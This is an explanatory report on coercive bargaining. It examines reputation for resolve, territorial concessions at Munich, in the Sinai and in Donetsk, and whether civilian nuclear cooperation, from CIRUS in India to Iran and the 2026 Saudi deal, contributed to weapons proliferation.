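Comparing each pair with itself over time removes permanent differences of this kind, but not temporary ones, such as a budget crisis that leads a state to yield one year and attracts a challenger the next. The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If governments concede mainly where they expect no further demands, as they should under Treisman's model, the recorded concessions will look safer than the refused ones would have been.

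A reply in War on the Rocks questioned whether the statistical tests behind these results measure reputation for resolve at all. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point to civil conflicts, where governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges. But concessions to separatists may include money or local power, so this evidence too may mix the effect of reputation with the effect of strengthening the opponent.

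According to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, scholars increasingly agree that international reputations exist and attach to both states and leaders. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a dissertation that combines survey experiments, dispute data and historical cases, finds that backing down harms a state's reputation when other things are equal, but that fighting can also harm it if the war leaves visible signs of weariness.

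### Why strong states' threats often fail

If targets fear that one concession will lead to another, they should sometimes refuse a demand even when resisting would hurt them more than meeting that demand alone. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this idea to explain why compellent threats, which demand that a target do something or give something up, often fail against much weaker states.

Suppose the target would lose 10 by conceding to a demand and 15 by resisting. It should concede if it expects no further demands. But if conceding raises the chance of a later loss of 20 by 40 percentage points, the expected loss from conceding rises to 18, so the target should resist. The challenger could still succeed by offering something worth more than 3 in return, or by reducing its demand so that the immediate loss is less than 7.

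A well-informed challenger would make this adjustment, so the target's fear of further demands does not by itself explain why demands fail. Sechser argues that military strength adds to the information problems that keep challengers from calculating it correctly. In the example, a challenger that estimated the target's fear of later losses at 4 instead of 8 would wrongly expect its original demand to succeed.

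A target may resist a threat for reasons other than worry about its next negotiation, so a failed threat does not show that it had this worry. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) finds that strong states succeed in coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that targets often fear they will be punished even if they comply. He studies efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The survey experiments in *Coercion and Provocation* found that threats can increase a target's resolve, with suggestive evidence that honour and vengeance contribute along with reputation.

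*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) offers more direct evidence by comparing challengers that differ in their ability to return. It examined more than 200 coercive threats and found support for the claim that targets concede more readily when they do not expect future challenges. Both explanations for repeated demands predict this, because a challenger that cannot return cannot use its new strength or what it has learned. The finding suggests that outside limits on a challenger can make conceding safer. The target would lose that protection if the concession strengthened the challenger enough to escape those limits.

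## What happened when states gave up militarily valuable land?

Germany faced almost no outside limits on how it used the Sudetenland after taking it from Czechoslovakia in 1938, and within six months it had taken the rest of the Czech lands. Egypt accepted many limits on its use of the Sinai peninsula when it recovered the land from Israel between 1974 and 1982, and the two countries have not fought a war since. Russia now demands the fortified part of Donetsk region that Ukraine still holds.

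### The Sudetenland, 1938

The Sudetenland was the mountainous border region where most of Czechoslovakia's German speakers lived. It contained much of the country's heavy industry and its main line of fortifications. World History Encyclopedia's *Hitler's Occupation of Czechoslovakia* lists the industry and the fortifications among the country's greatest assets, along with a well-equipped army of about a million men.

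On 30 September 1938 Germany, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich that German troops would occupy the Sudetenland between 1 and 10 October. Czechoslovakia, which had no seat at the conference, was required to leave all installations undamaged, so Germany received a working defensive line in ten days. In return, Hitler said he had no more territorial claims in Europe, and Britain and France offered to guarantee the new border.

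Powell uses the Munich agreement on Czechoslovakia as an example of bargaining over a source of military power. Before the agreement, the country could put about 34 divisions behind its fortifications. Afterwards it still had an army but no defensible border. In March 1939 Hitler threatened to attack, and the Czechoslovak president gave in without a battle. Fearon's model predicts this kind of surrender once a state expects to lose more from a war than it would gain. Slovakia had just declared independence, and Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, said this had ended Britain's guarantee to Czechoslovakia.

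Much of the military gain came with this second step. The military historian Murray (2014) finds that captured Czech arms equipped four German infantry divisions and all the Waffen SS divisions that invaded France in 1940. The captured equipment could supply as many as fifteen infantry divisions, according to the highest estimates. Germany also gained stocks of raw materials and foreign currency, as well as the Skoda arms works, which was still producing weapons for it in 1945. Skoda's main plant was in Plzeň, outside the land ceded at Munich, but Czechoslovakia could no longer defend it.

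Germany's new strength only partly explains why it made a second demand. Before the war its industry could not fill 59 per cent of the armed forces' orders, and in January 1939 Hitler cut their steel allocation by 30 per cent and their aluminium by 47 per cent. Murray argues that Hitler decided to occupy the rest of Czechoslovakia because of these shortages. On this account, he already had a motive for the second demand, and Munich made it easy to act on.

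### What British leaders believed

In March 1938 Chamberlain wrote to his sister that nothing Britain or France could do would save Czechoslovakia if Germany wanted to overrun it. If he was right, the Allies would lose the Czechoslovak army whether or not they conceded the Sudetenland, so conceding it would weaken them little. But even a losing Czechoslovak army could have tied down and damaged the German army, so it still had some value to the Allies.

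British officials were also unsure what Hitler wanted. Powell quotes Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, who wrote after Germany annexed Austria that absorbing the Sudeten Germans might be only the first step in an eastward expansion. Cadogan still advised against rushing to that conclusion. By the last days of August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

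The theory of power-shifting goods implies that Britain should have asked how strong Germany would be after the concession. According to Murray, one minister, Oliver Stanley, asked what would happen if the Allies handed over Czechoslovakia and had to fight Germany a year later. He asked too late for the military chiefs to complete a study, and the cabinet never discussed it. The chiefs' gloomy forecasts in the summer of 1938 were about a war that year, and Murray suspects they exaggerated the danger to get more money for defence. Munich therefore does not show how a fully informed government would have bargained.

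### Did the agreement buy time?

According to the buying-time interpretation in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, British leaders believed that the balance of power had turned in Germany's favour by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. This is a claim about their intentions, so it could be correct even if the policy failed. The table compares the forces at the time of Munich with those available later.

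| | Autumn 1938 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovak army | About 34 divisions, with fortifications | None after March 1939 |
| German armoured divisions | 3, all with light tanks | 6 by September 1939; 10 by May 1940, of which 3 had Czech tanks |
| British divisions available for the continent | 2, under-equipped | 4 by October 1939; 10 in the front line by May 1940 |
| British air defence | Hurricanes and Spitfires just entering serial production; radar along part of the coast | Many more modern fighters, and radar covering most of Britain, by September 1939 |

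On land, the Allies lost more than they gained. Britain added two divisions in the first year after Munich, while the Allies lost the whole Czechoslovak army and Germany doubled its armoured divisions. Germany would have built some of those divisions without Munich. But three of the seven it added by May 1940 depended on Czech tanks, and Murray notes that even with all ten, Germany only just broke through the French defences.

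Britain made good use of the year after Munich to strengthen its air defences. In a September 1938 report quoted in Crossland's *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, the Air Ministry admitted that preparedness for war was "not at a high level", especially in home defence. Murray argues, however, that Britain did not yet need strong air defences. Barely half of Germany's combat aircraft were ready for operations, and they would have had to fly from bases in Germany. They came within easy reach of southern England only after Germany defeated France, partly with captured Czech tanks.

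These figures favour Murray's view that the Allies were in a worse position in 1939 than in 1938, but they do not show that the Allies would have won in 1938. Murray accepts that nobody can predict what Poland and the Soviet Union would have done, and that the French army was poorly prepared to attack.

The evidence on Chamberlain's intentions also counts against the view that he wanted to buy time at Munich. Bouverie (2019), in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, says that Halifax and other ministers urged him to speed up rearmament and that he refused because he believed he had brought back peace. Murray says that Britain ordered more fighters only by extending a two-year contract to three years, without raising the rate of production. Chamberlain also resisted a larger army budget until late February 1939.

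*When states appease* (2014) argues that Chamberlain had another motive: he faced strong party and electoral pressure to spend money at home, and appeasement let him reduce the danger from Germany without giving up his domestic aims. Rearmament had begun well before Munich, so a delay could help Britain even if Chamberlain was not trying to gain time to rearm. The buying-time explanation also covers British policy throughout the 1930s, and it may fit other ministers and the military chiefs better than Chamberlain.

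### Returning the Sinai in stages

Israel captured the Sinai from Egypt in 1967. The peninsula is roughly 200 kilometres wide between the Suez Canal and the Israeli border, so an Egyptian army based behind the canal would have to cross a desert to attack Israel. The Sinai also contained air bases, oilfields, and the Mitla and Gidi passes, which control main routes east from the canal. By giving it back, Israel risked facing a hostile army on its border.

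Israel gave back the Sinai in stages. Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal in October 1973, and in January 1974 the two countries agreed to separate their armies. Israel withdrew to a line about 20 kilometres east of the canal but kept the passes. Egypt kept a strip on the east bank, and a United Nations force occupied a buffer zone between the armies. Each country could keep at most 7,000 men and 30 tanks in a limited-force zone on its side of the buffer.

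Under a second agreement, in September 1975, Israel gave up the passes and the oilfields at Abu Rudeis. The ceiling in the limited-force zones rose only to 8,000 men and 75 tanks. Israel and Egypt could each operate a surveillance station near the passes. Up to 200 American civilians ran three more watch stations and fields of electronic sensors, which could detect an army moving towards the passes. The United States also promised to help Israel obtain oil and arms.

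Under the peace treaty of March 1979, Israel returned the rest, withdrawing from the western two-thirds of the peninsula by January 1980 and from the remainder by April 1982. Egypt established diplomatic relations after the first phase, while Israel still held the eastern third. Each side could therefore see whether the other was keeping its word before completing its own part. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was assassinated in October 1981, but his successor kept the treaty and Israel completed the withdrawal.

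The treaty divided the land into four zones, each with its own limit on forces.

| Zone | Location | Largest permitted force |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, next to the canal | One Egyptian mechanised division, with up to 22,000 men and 230 tanks |
| B | Central Sinai | Four battalions of Egyptian border troops, with up to 4,000 men and light weapons |
| C | Eastern Sinai, next to Israel | Egyptian civil police and international monitors |
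| D | A narrow strip inside Israel | Four Israeli infantry battalions, with up to 4,000 men and no tanks |

The treaty provided for United Nations monitors, but the Soviet Union opposed the treaty and the Security Council did not approve a force. Egypt, Israel and the United States instead created the Multinational Force and Observers, which began work in April 1982. President Carter also promised in writing that if either side violated the treaty or threatened to, the United States would consult both and take whatever action it considered appropriate. This was much weaker than a promise to fight, but the United States supported it with large amounts of aid to both countries. It also helped pay for two new Israeli air bases in the Negev desert, which replaced bases in the Sinai.

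### How demilitarisation limits the change in the odds

A state may own and use demilitarised land but may not keep significant forces there. Egypt recovered Sinai's oil and towns and the prestige of ruling the whole peninsula, but much less of the land's value for attacking Israel. Demilitarisation thus separated the other benefits of the land from most of its military value, as Chadefaux's result about peaceful bargaining requires.

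Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and ceding a border region outright would cut this to 30 per cent. Suppose also that both states are very patient, the receiver is dissatisfied, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Under these conditions, Powell's threshold is 25 percentage points, and any larger shift guarantees war. Ceding the region outright would cause a 30-point shift, so the states cannot settle peacefully that way. If demilitarisation kept the giver's chance at 50 per cent, the shift would be only 10 points, and a peaceful transfer could be possible.

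The receiver can still send troops into the zone, so the odds depend on how quickly it could occupy the zone and how quickly the giver could respond. If the receiver needs a week and the giver can detect the movement and mobilise in three days, the giver keeps most of its original chance. If the receiver can bring its army in unnoticed, the giver's chance falls back towards 30 per cent. The early-warning stations in the Sinai therefore partly replaced the Israeli troops who had been in the passes.

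The Sinai had also been a buffer before 1967. After an earlier war, the United Nations stationed troops on the Egyptian side from 1957. In May 1967 Egypt ordered them to leave and moved its army towards the border. Israel had enough warning to mobilise, but this did not prevent war, and Israel attacked within three weeks. The 1979 treaty removes one weakness of that arrangement by not letting either side dismiss the international monitors on its own, but the monitors still cannot stop an army that decides to ignore them.

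Demilitarisation also needs someone willing to enforce it. The Treaty of Versailles barred German forces from the Rhineland, and Britain and Italy guaranteed the demilitarised zone in the Locarno treaties of 1925. When German troops entered it in March 1936, the violation was obvious, but neither guarantor acted and France did not send its army.

### The dispute over Egyptian deployments

The treaty allows Egypt and Israel to revise the Sinai limits by agreement. After 2011 Israel accepted larger Egyptian deployments against Islamist militants in the northern Sinai. The deployments helped both countries but made violations harder to identify. A battalion that entered with Israel's consent could stay after its task was over, and bases built for fighting militants could also support a conventional army.

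This became a public dispute in 2025, during the war in Gaza. Israeli officials said that Egypt had sent forces beyond the agreed levels, extended runways so fighter aircraft could use them, and built underground facilities that might hold missiles. In September Israel asked the United States to press Egypt to reduce its presence. Egypt's State Information Service replied that the forces were there to secure the border and that Egypt had coordinated the deployments with the other parties to the treaty. Egypt also feared that the fighting would drive large numbers of Palestinians into the Sinai.

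Israel and Egypt disagreed about how much Israel had approved and what the new facilities were for. Outside monitors can count tanks more easily than they can determine the purpose of a tunnel or a runway. As in Wolitzky's model of unobserved claims, this uncertainty could lead to a conflict that neither side would want if it could see the deployments clearly. In this dispute, though, the arrangement also worked as intended, because Israel could complain about specific deployments while the Egyptian army on the border was still far below its normal wartime strength.

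### The demand for the rest of Donetsk

Russia wants Ukraine to withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region that the Russian army has not captured. That part includes the "belt of fortresses", a defensive line through the cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk. According to Fakti.bg's *Russia Calls for a New Security Architecture in Europe*, Russia also claims all of the Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. It demands limits on Ukraine's army and a ban on foreign troops in the country.

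President Putin presents Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions) as already belonging to Russia, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). In October, a source close to the Kremlin cited in h.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) said Putin would return to negotiations only after receiving the roughly 11 per cent of Donbas that Ukraine still held. Talks resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 November without a Ukrainian withdrawal, so Putin either dropped that condition or never firmly held it.

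Ukraine refuses to withdraw voluntarily. UNIAN's *Trump's Special Representative Revealed Details of Negotiations to End the War* reports that Ukraine considers a ceasefire along the current front line an acceptable basis for talks. President Zelensky's objection to withdrawing closely matches the theory. Standart's *Зеленски категоричен* quotes him as saying that if a country chooses to give up part of itself, no security guarantee can ensure that it will not have to give up more.

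The American position is less clear, because most accounts of it come from Ukrainian officials:

- In October, Meduza relayed a report in The Economist that a new American plan would create a demilitarised zone in Donbas. Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in return for investment and membership of the European Union.
- Also in October, The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. demands Ukraine withdraw forces from Donbas, offers no concessions* (2026) reported a claim by an unnamed source in the Ukrainian government. The source said that Washington was pressing for a complete withdrawal and offering nothing in return.
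- In November, Zelensky said that American negotiators had asked for the first time whether Ukraine would leave Donbas if it joined NATO. The White House has not confirmed this, and Zelensky suggested that Ukrainians could vote on any comprehensive proposal of that kind.

At the start of December 2026 the two sides had not agreed on territory or guarantees. Washington wants the parties to settle both together, and had asked Moscow to accept guarantees modelled on NATO's Articles 4 and 5, which cover consultation and collective defence. After the American envoys briefed senators on 1 December, Fakti.bg's *Witkoff* reported that nobody had set a date for the next round, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the talks had not been productive so far. Jared Kushner, one of the envoys, said the leaders' private positions differed greatly from their public ones. He hoped to share a set of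 American and European proposals with Russia very soon, according to Vivdych (2026) in *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*.

Withdrawing would weaken Ukraine less if it could quickly build a comparable line further west, or if Russia would soon capture the present belt anyway. Even in the second case, Ukraine would lose the chance to inflict damage on Russian forces as they fought for the belt. A demilitarised zone would offer less protection than the one in the Sinai, because it would be a few dozen kilometres deep instead of about 200, and Russian troops could reach the empty fortifications quickly. Russia also demands a smaller Ukrainian army and no foreign troops, and meeting those demands would rule out two of the main ways to compensate Ukraine for the loss.

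### Comparing the cases

| | Sudetenland | Sinai | Donetsk, as Russia demands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the military odds | Large: Czechoslovakia lost its defensible border | Reduced by distance and limits on forces | Probably large, depending on Ukraine's next defensive line |
| Staging | Ten days | Eight years, in several withdrawals | Not agreed |
| Monitoring | None of German forces | Sensors, flights and international observers | Not agreed |
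| Outside guarantors | Britain and France, who did not act in March 1939 | The United States, with aid and a promise to consult | Under discussion; Russia rejects foreign troops |
| Receiver's aims | Far beyond the ceded land | Mainly to recover its own territory | Disputed; Russia's stated claims extend beyond Donetsk |

The Sinai case shows that ceding militarily valuable land does not always lead to larger demands. After 1982 Egypt's remaining claim was to Taba, a small strip of beach that it said the treaty already covered, and Israel handed it over in 1989 after arbitrators ruled for Egypt. Munich shows that a larger demand can follow such a concession, and that the weakened state can no longer resist it. Neither case shows how often each outcome occurs.

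The two completed cases also differ in almost every row of the table, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. Egypt might have kept the peace without sensors or observers, because it wanted American support and had suffered badly in several wars. Hitler might have broken any arrangement. Israel, unlike Czechoslovakia, was also strong enough to defend itself after withdrawing. Comparing the Sinai before 1967 with the Sinai after 1979 involves the same land and the same two states, but Egypt's leaders, alliances and aims had changed.

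People also remember these cases because their outcomes were striking. DiMuccio (1998), in *Review Essay*, argues that journalists, politicians and many scholars took their very negative view of appeasement from Britain's failure in the 1930s and largely ignored serious research. Concessions that quietly settle a dispute attract less attention, as do demands that a state drops after its neighbour refuses. A fairer test would compare many transfers of similar military value and include land that states refused to give up. It would also have to judge each receiver's aims from what the giver knew at the time, because later behaviour makes those aims look much clearer than they were.

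## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology spread nuclear weapons?

In some countries it did. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in a reactor that Canada had given it for research. But dozens of countries accepted civilian help and never tried to build a bomb, and researchers disagree about whether such help made weapons more likely overall.

Suppliers mostly helped countries with which they had no serious dispute, so the nuclear record tests the bargaining models only indirectly. The bomb strengthened India against Pakistan and China, but it did not lead India to demand more from Canada, one of its nuclear suppliers. The record is better evidence of when shared technology became military power than of whether recipients used that power against their suppliers.

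### What Atoms for Peace offered

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, including in medicine, agriculture and power generation. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), he suggested that all nuclear nations hand over weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which could share them with other countries.

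In return, Eisenhower expected that material in the shared pool would be unavailable for American or Soviet bombs and that the countries receiving it would use it only for peaceful purposes. The pool never became large. Instead, the United States signed agreements with individual countries, supplying research reactors, fuel and training in exchange for a promise of peaceful use and, usually, some right to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 and gradually took over most of the inspections.

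The offer was risky because civilian nuclear technology can also bring military power. Its peaceful and military uses are harder to separate than those of the Sinai, where demilitarisation partly succeeded.

### Which parts of a civilian programme help a weapons effort

A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) describes how a civilian programme can help produce both, but thinks most analysts overstate the danger.

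Uranium-fuelled reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen) are the most suitable for making weapons plutonium, but the light-water reactors common in power stations can make it too. The plutonium stays mixed with radioactive waste until a reprocessing plant separates it, so a country with a reactor but no such plant has no plutonium it can use in a bomb.

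Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. Producing reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, because the plant has to remove the most unwanted uranium at the beginning.

Engineers calculate this work using the function V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x), where x is the proportion of uranium-235. They multiply the mass of the product and of the waste by their values of V, add the two results, and subtract the starting material's mass times its value of V. The table uses this formula and assumes the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

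| Level reached | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 98 per cent |

Limiting an enrichment plant to producing 5 per cent enriched uranium restricts how the owner may run it, but hardly reduces its capacity to make bomb material. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort), if a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the quantity the IAEA uses as a yardstick. Fuel for a large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 SWU a year, so a plant that could fuel one such reactor could instead make material for about 18 bombs a year. If it started with a stock of 5 per cent enriched uranium, it could in principle make enough for one bomb in less than a week, ignoring the time needed to rearrange the machines.

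A civilian programme also trains scientists and engineers, who acquire some of the tacit knowledge that a blueprint leaves out. Miller also warns that a nuclear bureaucracy may press for a weapons programme to increase its own budget or prestige, and that a government can buy weapons-related technology while claiming it wants only electricity.

### India

In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States supplied about 21 tons of heavy water for it. The reactor, which became known as CIRUS, started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, so India did not need to import enriched fuel. A reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. Running two-thirds of the time, CIRUS could make nearly 9 kilograms a year, slightly more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA uses as its benchmark for one bomb.

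India promised Canada and the United States that it would use their help for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement explicitly ruled out a "peaceful" nuclear explosion or gave inspectors access to the reactor. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States between 1955 and 1974. India built its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, using a method that the United States had declassified, and by the mid-1960s it could separate plutonium.

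Much of this help arrived before India had a strong military reason to want a bomb. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. In the early 1970s, Canada and the United States warned India that they would regard even a peaceful explosion as a breach of its promises. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. The government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking any agreement.

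Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 it published common export rules that called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. A 1978 American law went further by generally barring reactor and fuel exports to countries without nuclear weapons unless they opened all their nuclear activities to inspection.

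The new restrictions delayed India's power programme, but its engineers kept the knowledge they had already gained. India completed a reactor that Canada had helped to start, and in 1985 it began operating a larger plutonium-producing reactor of its own. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main export restriction at the request of the United States, which by then wanted closer relations.

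India might have built a bomb without foreign help, because it had capable physicists and its own uranium. The help most likely saved it time. By the time China's nuclear test gave India a stronger reason to build a bomb, India already had a reactor, trained staff and a nearly complete reprocessing plant.

### Iran

The United States also supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, which started up in 1967 with highly enriched fuel. American help ended after the 1979 revolution, and Argentina later supplied fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to about that level itself, saying the reactor needed the fuel. Enriching uranium to that level takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the reactor gave Iran a civilian justification for doing most of that work.

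Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts for enriching uranium from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had taken designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. The United States did not supply Iran's enrichment technology. Iran says its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

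Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021. By the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level. The head of the IAEA said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) lists the Tehran reactor among the undamaged sites that Iran allowed inspectors to visit later that year.

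The United States and Israel were fighting Iran again in July 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that by mid-November the agency still could not determine how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Inspectors had never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing began.

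### What the statistics show

India and Iran are well known because their nuclear programmes went so far, so they are weak evidence of how often civilian help leads to weapons. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing many countries over many years. They typically estimate whether a country was more likely to start a weapons programme or obtain a weapon after receiving help, accounting for other factors such as wealth and conflict.

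In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that even research reactors and training for scientists made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. His data covered more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He developed the argument in his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) focuses on sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon design, enrichment or reprocessing plants, or weapons-grade material. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) examined technical help from the IAEA.

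| Researchers | What they counted | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements between countries | More agreements went with a higher risk of seeking and acquiring weapons |
| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance | Recipients were more likely to acquire weapons |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle | Recipients had a higher risk of a weapons effort |
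| Miller | Nuclear energy programmes | Countries with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons |

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of help. Miller counted power reactors, including those under construction, so his result does not show that research reactors such as CIRUS are safe. The agreements Fuhrmann studied differ greatly in importance, and some may have led to little actual help. Kroenig studied the kind of help closest to bomb-making, so the link he found is not surprising.

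*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to Fuhrmann's article from several researchers. One difficulty with his finding is that a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. Another is that suppliers do not choose recipients at random. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that they used nuclear cooperation to strengthen allies and to support the enemies of their enemies. Such countries often face serious threats, which could lead them both to receive help and to want weapons. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not fully remove it, because researchers cannot observe what leaders secretly want.

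More than 15 countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor began operating in 1954. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) already had an energy programme when they started, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), a press release about Miller's work. This count can mislead because few countries had energy programmes in the early decades. It is more useful to compare the yearly risk that a country starts seeking weapons with and without an energy programme.

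CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* objects that countries with nuclear energy programmes were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in any given year as countries without them, if an energy programme means a power reactor in operation or under construction. This does not contradict Miller's finding of no statistically significant difference, because weapons programmes are so rare that chance could produce a large gap.

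Suppose that countries with energy programmes started 5 weapons programmes in 1,000 country-years, and other countries started 12 in 5,000. The yearly risk would be 0.5 per cent in the first group, about twice the 0.24 per cent in the second. But if the true risk were the same in both groups, at least 5 of the 17 starts would still fall in the first group by chance about one time in seven. Data like these would be consistent both with energy programmes having no effect and with their doubling the risk.

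Miller gives two political reasons why the effect might be small. A country with a nuclear energy programme buys equipment from foreign companies and has reactors and scientists that intelligence agencies can watch, so other governments are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because a supplier can cut off its fuel or equipment. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry weakens this restraint, because the United States has less trade to withhold.

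### Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty a trade?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to facilitate the exchange of equipment and information for it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) treats this exchange of civilian technology for restraint as a fundamental bargain. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could develop nuclear weapons and only 9 that have, though they accept that alliances also contributed to this restraint. The next section examines their model of technology races.

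The political scientist Dane Swango objects that the treaty was not a trade of this kind. Its text partly supports him, since suppliers agree in general terms to cooperate but are not obliged to provide any particular reactor or plant. The United States had also been offering nuclear cooperation for more than a decade before the treaty, and suppliers continued to help some countries that refused to join. A government could therefore get some of the benefits, as India did, without promising restraint.

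Rebecca Davis Gibbons, another political scientist, has presented evidence that access to nuclear technology nevertheless drew states into the treaty. Swango and Gibbons can both be right, because governments may have joined in the hope of getting reactors even if the negotiators did not design the treaty as an exchange. Since 1978, export laws have also made it more like an exchange by requiring inspections as a condition of supply.

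Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never fully agreed on which technology it entitles them to. Iran says Article IV gives it a right to enrich uranium. The United States has long argued that the article covers neither enrichment nor reprocessing, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

### Promises, inspections and continued supply

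India received the CIRUS reactor in return for a promise, with no inspections. It could run the reactor without imported fuel, so the suppliers had little to withhold when they objected to how India planned to use it. Schwarz and Sonin's distinction between a single payment and a stream of payments explains much of the suppliers' weak position. A reactor, a design and a trained engineer are like a single payment, because the receiver already has them when it breaks the agreement. Imported fuel and spare parts are more like a stream, which the supplier can stop.

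South Korea was more dependent on the United States. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France while secretly exploring a nuclear weapon. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's power reactors and to reconsider wider cooperation, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The threat worked partly because South Korea still needed American finance and technology. But South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence, so the case cannot show that a threat to nuclear supply alone would have been enough.

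Inspectors can discover that a country is diverting nuclear material, but another government still has to respond. A government that still supplies the country can threaten to stop. Iran accepted inspections as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried out secret work anyway. American nuclear trade gave it little reason to stop after 1979, because that trade had already ended.

Conditional sharing has the better record, but it is unclear how much the conditions achieved, because governments that accept strict ones are often those least interested in weapons. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States and now operates four power reactors. Its restraint may reflect the agreement, its own preferences or its reliance on American protection. CIRUS is stronger evidence about sharing without strict conditions, because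 India used the supplied reactor to make the plutonium for its test.

The conditions a supplier attaches to a sale also depend on what other suppliers offer. Miller cites researchers who argue that competition between suppliers leads to a "race to the bottom" in export standards. A supplier that demands too much may lose the sale and its influence over the buyer, but relaxing its terms to win the sale may also leave it with little influence.

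### The Saudi agreement

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civilian nuclear agreement in July 2026. It would last about 30 years and allow American companies to sell the kingdom power reactors. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires such agreements and sets their minimum conditions. Congress can block one only by passing a resolution that can survive a presidential veto. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that the administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August.

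The American terms differ from those that the UAE accepted:

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Given up | Possible after a two-year joint study |
| Reprocessing | Given up | Only with American consent |
| IAEA's Additional Protocol | Required | Not required |
| Additional inspections | Under the protocol | Under a special arrangement for sites covered by the agreement |

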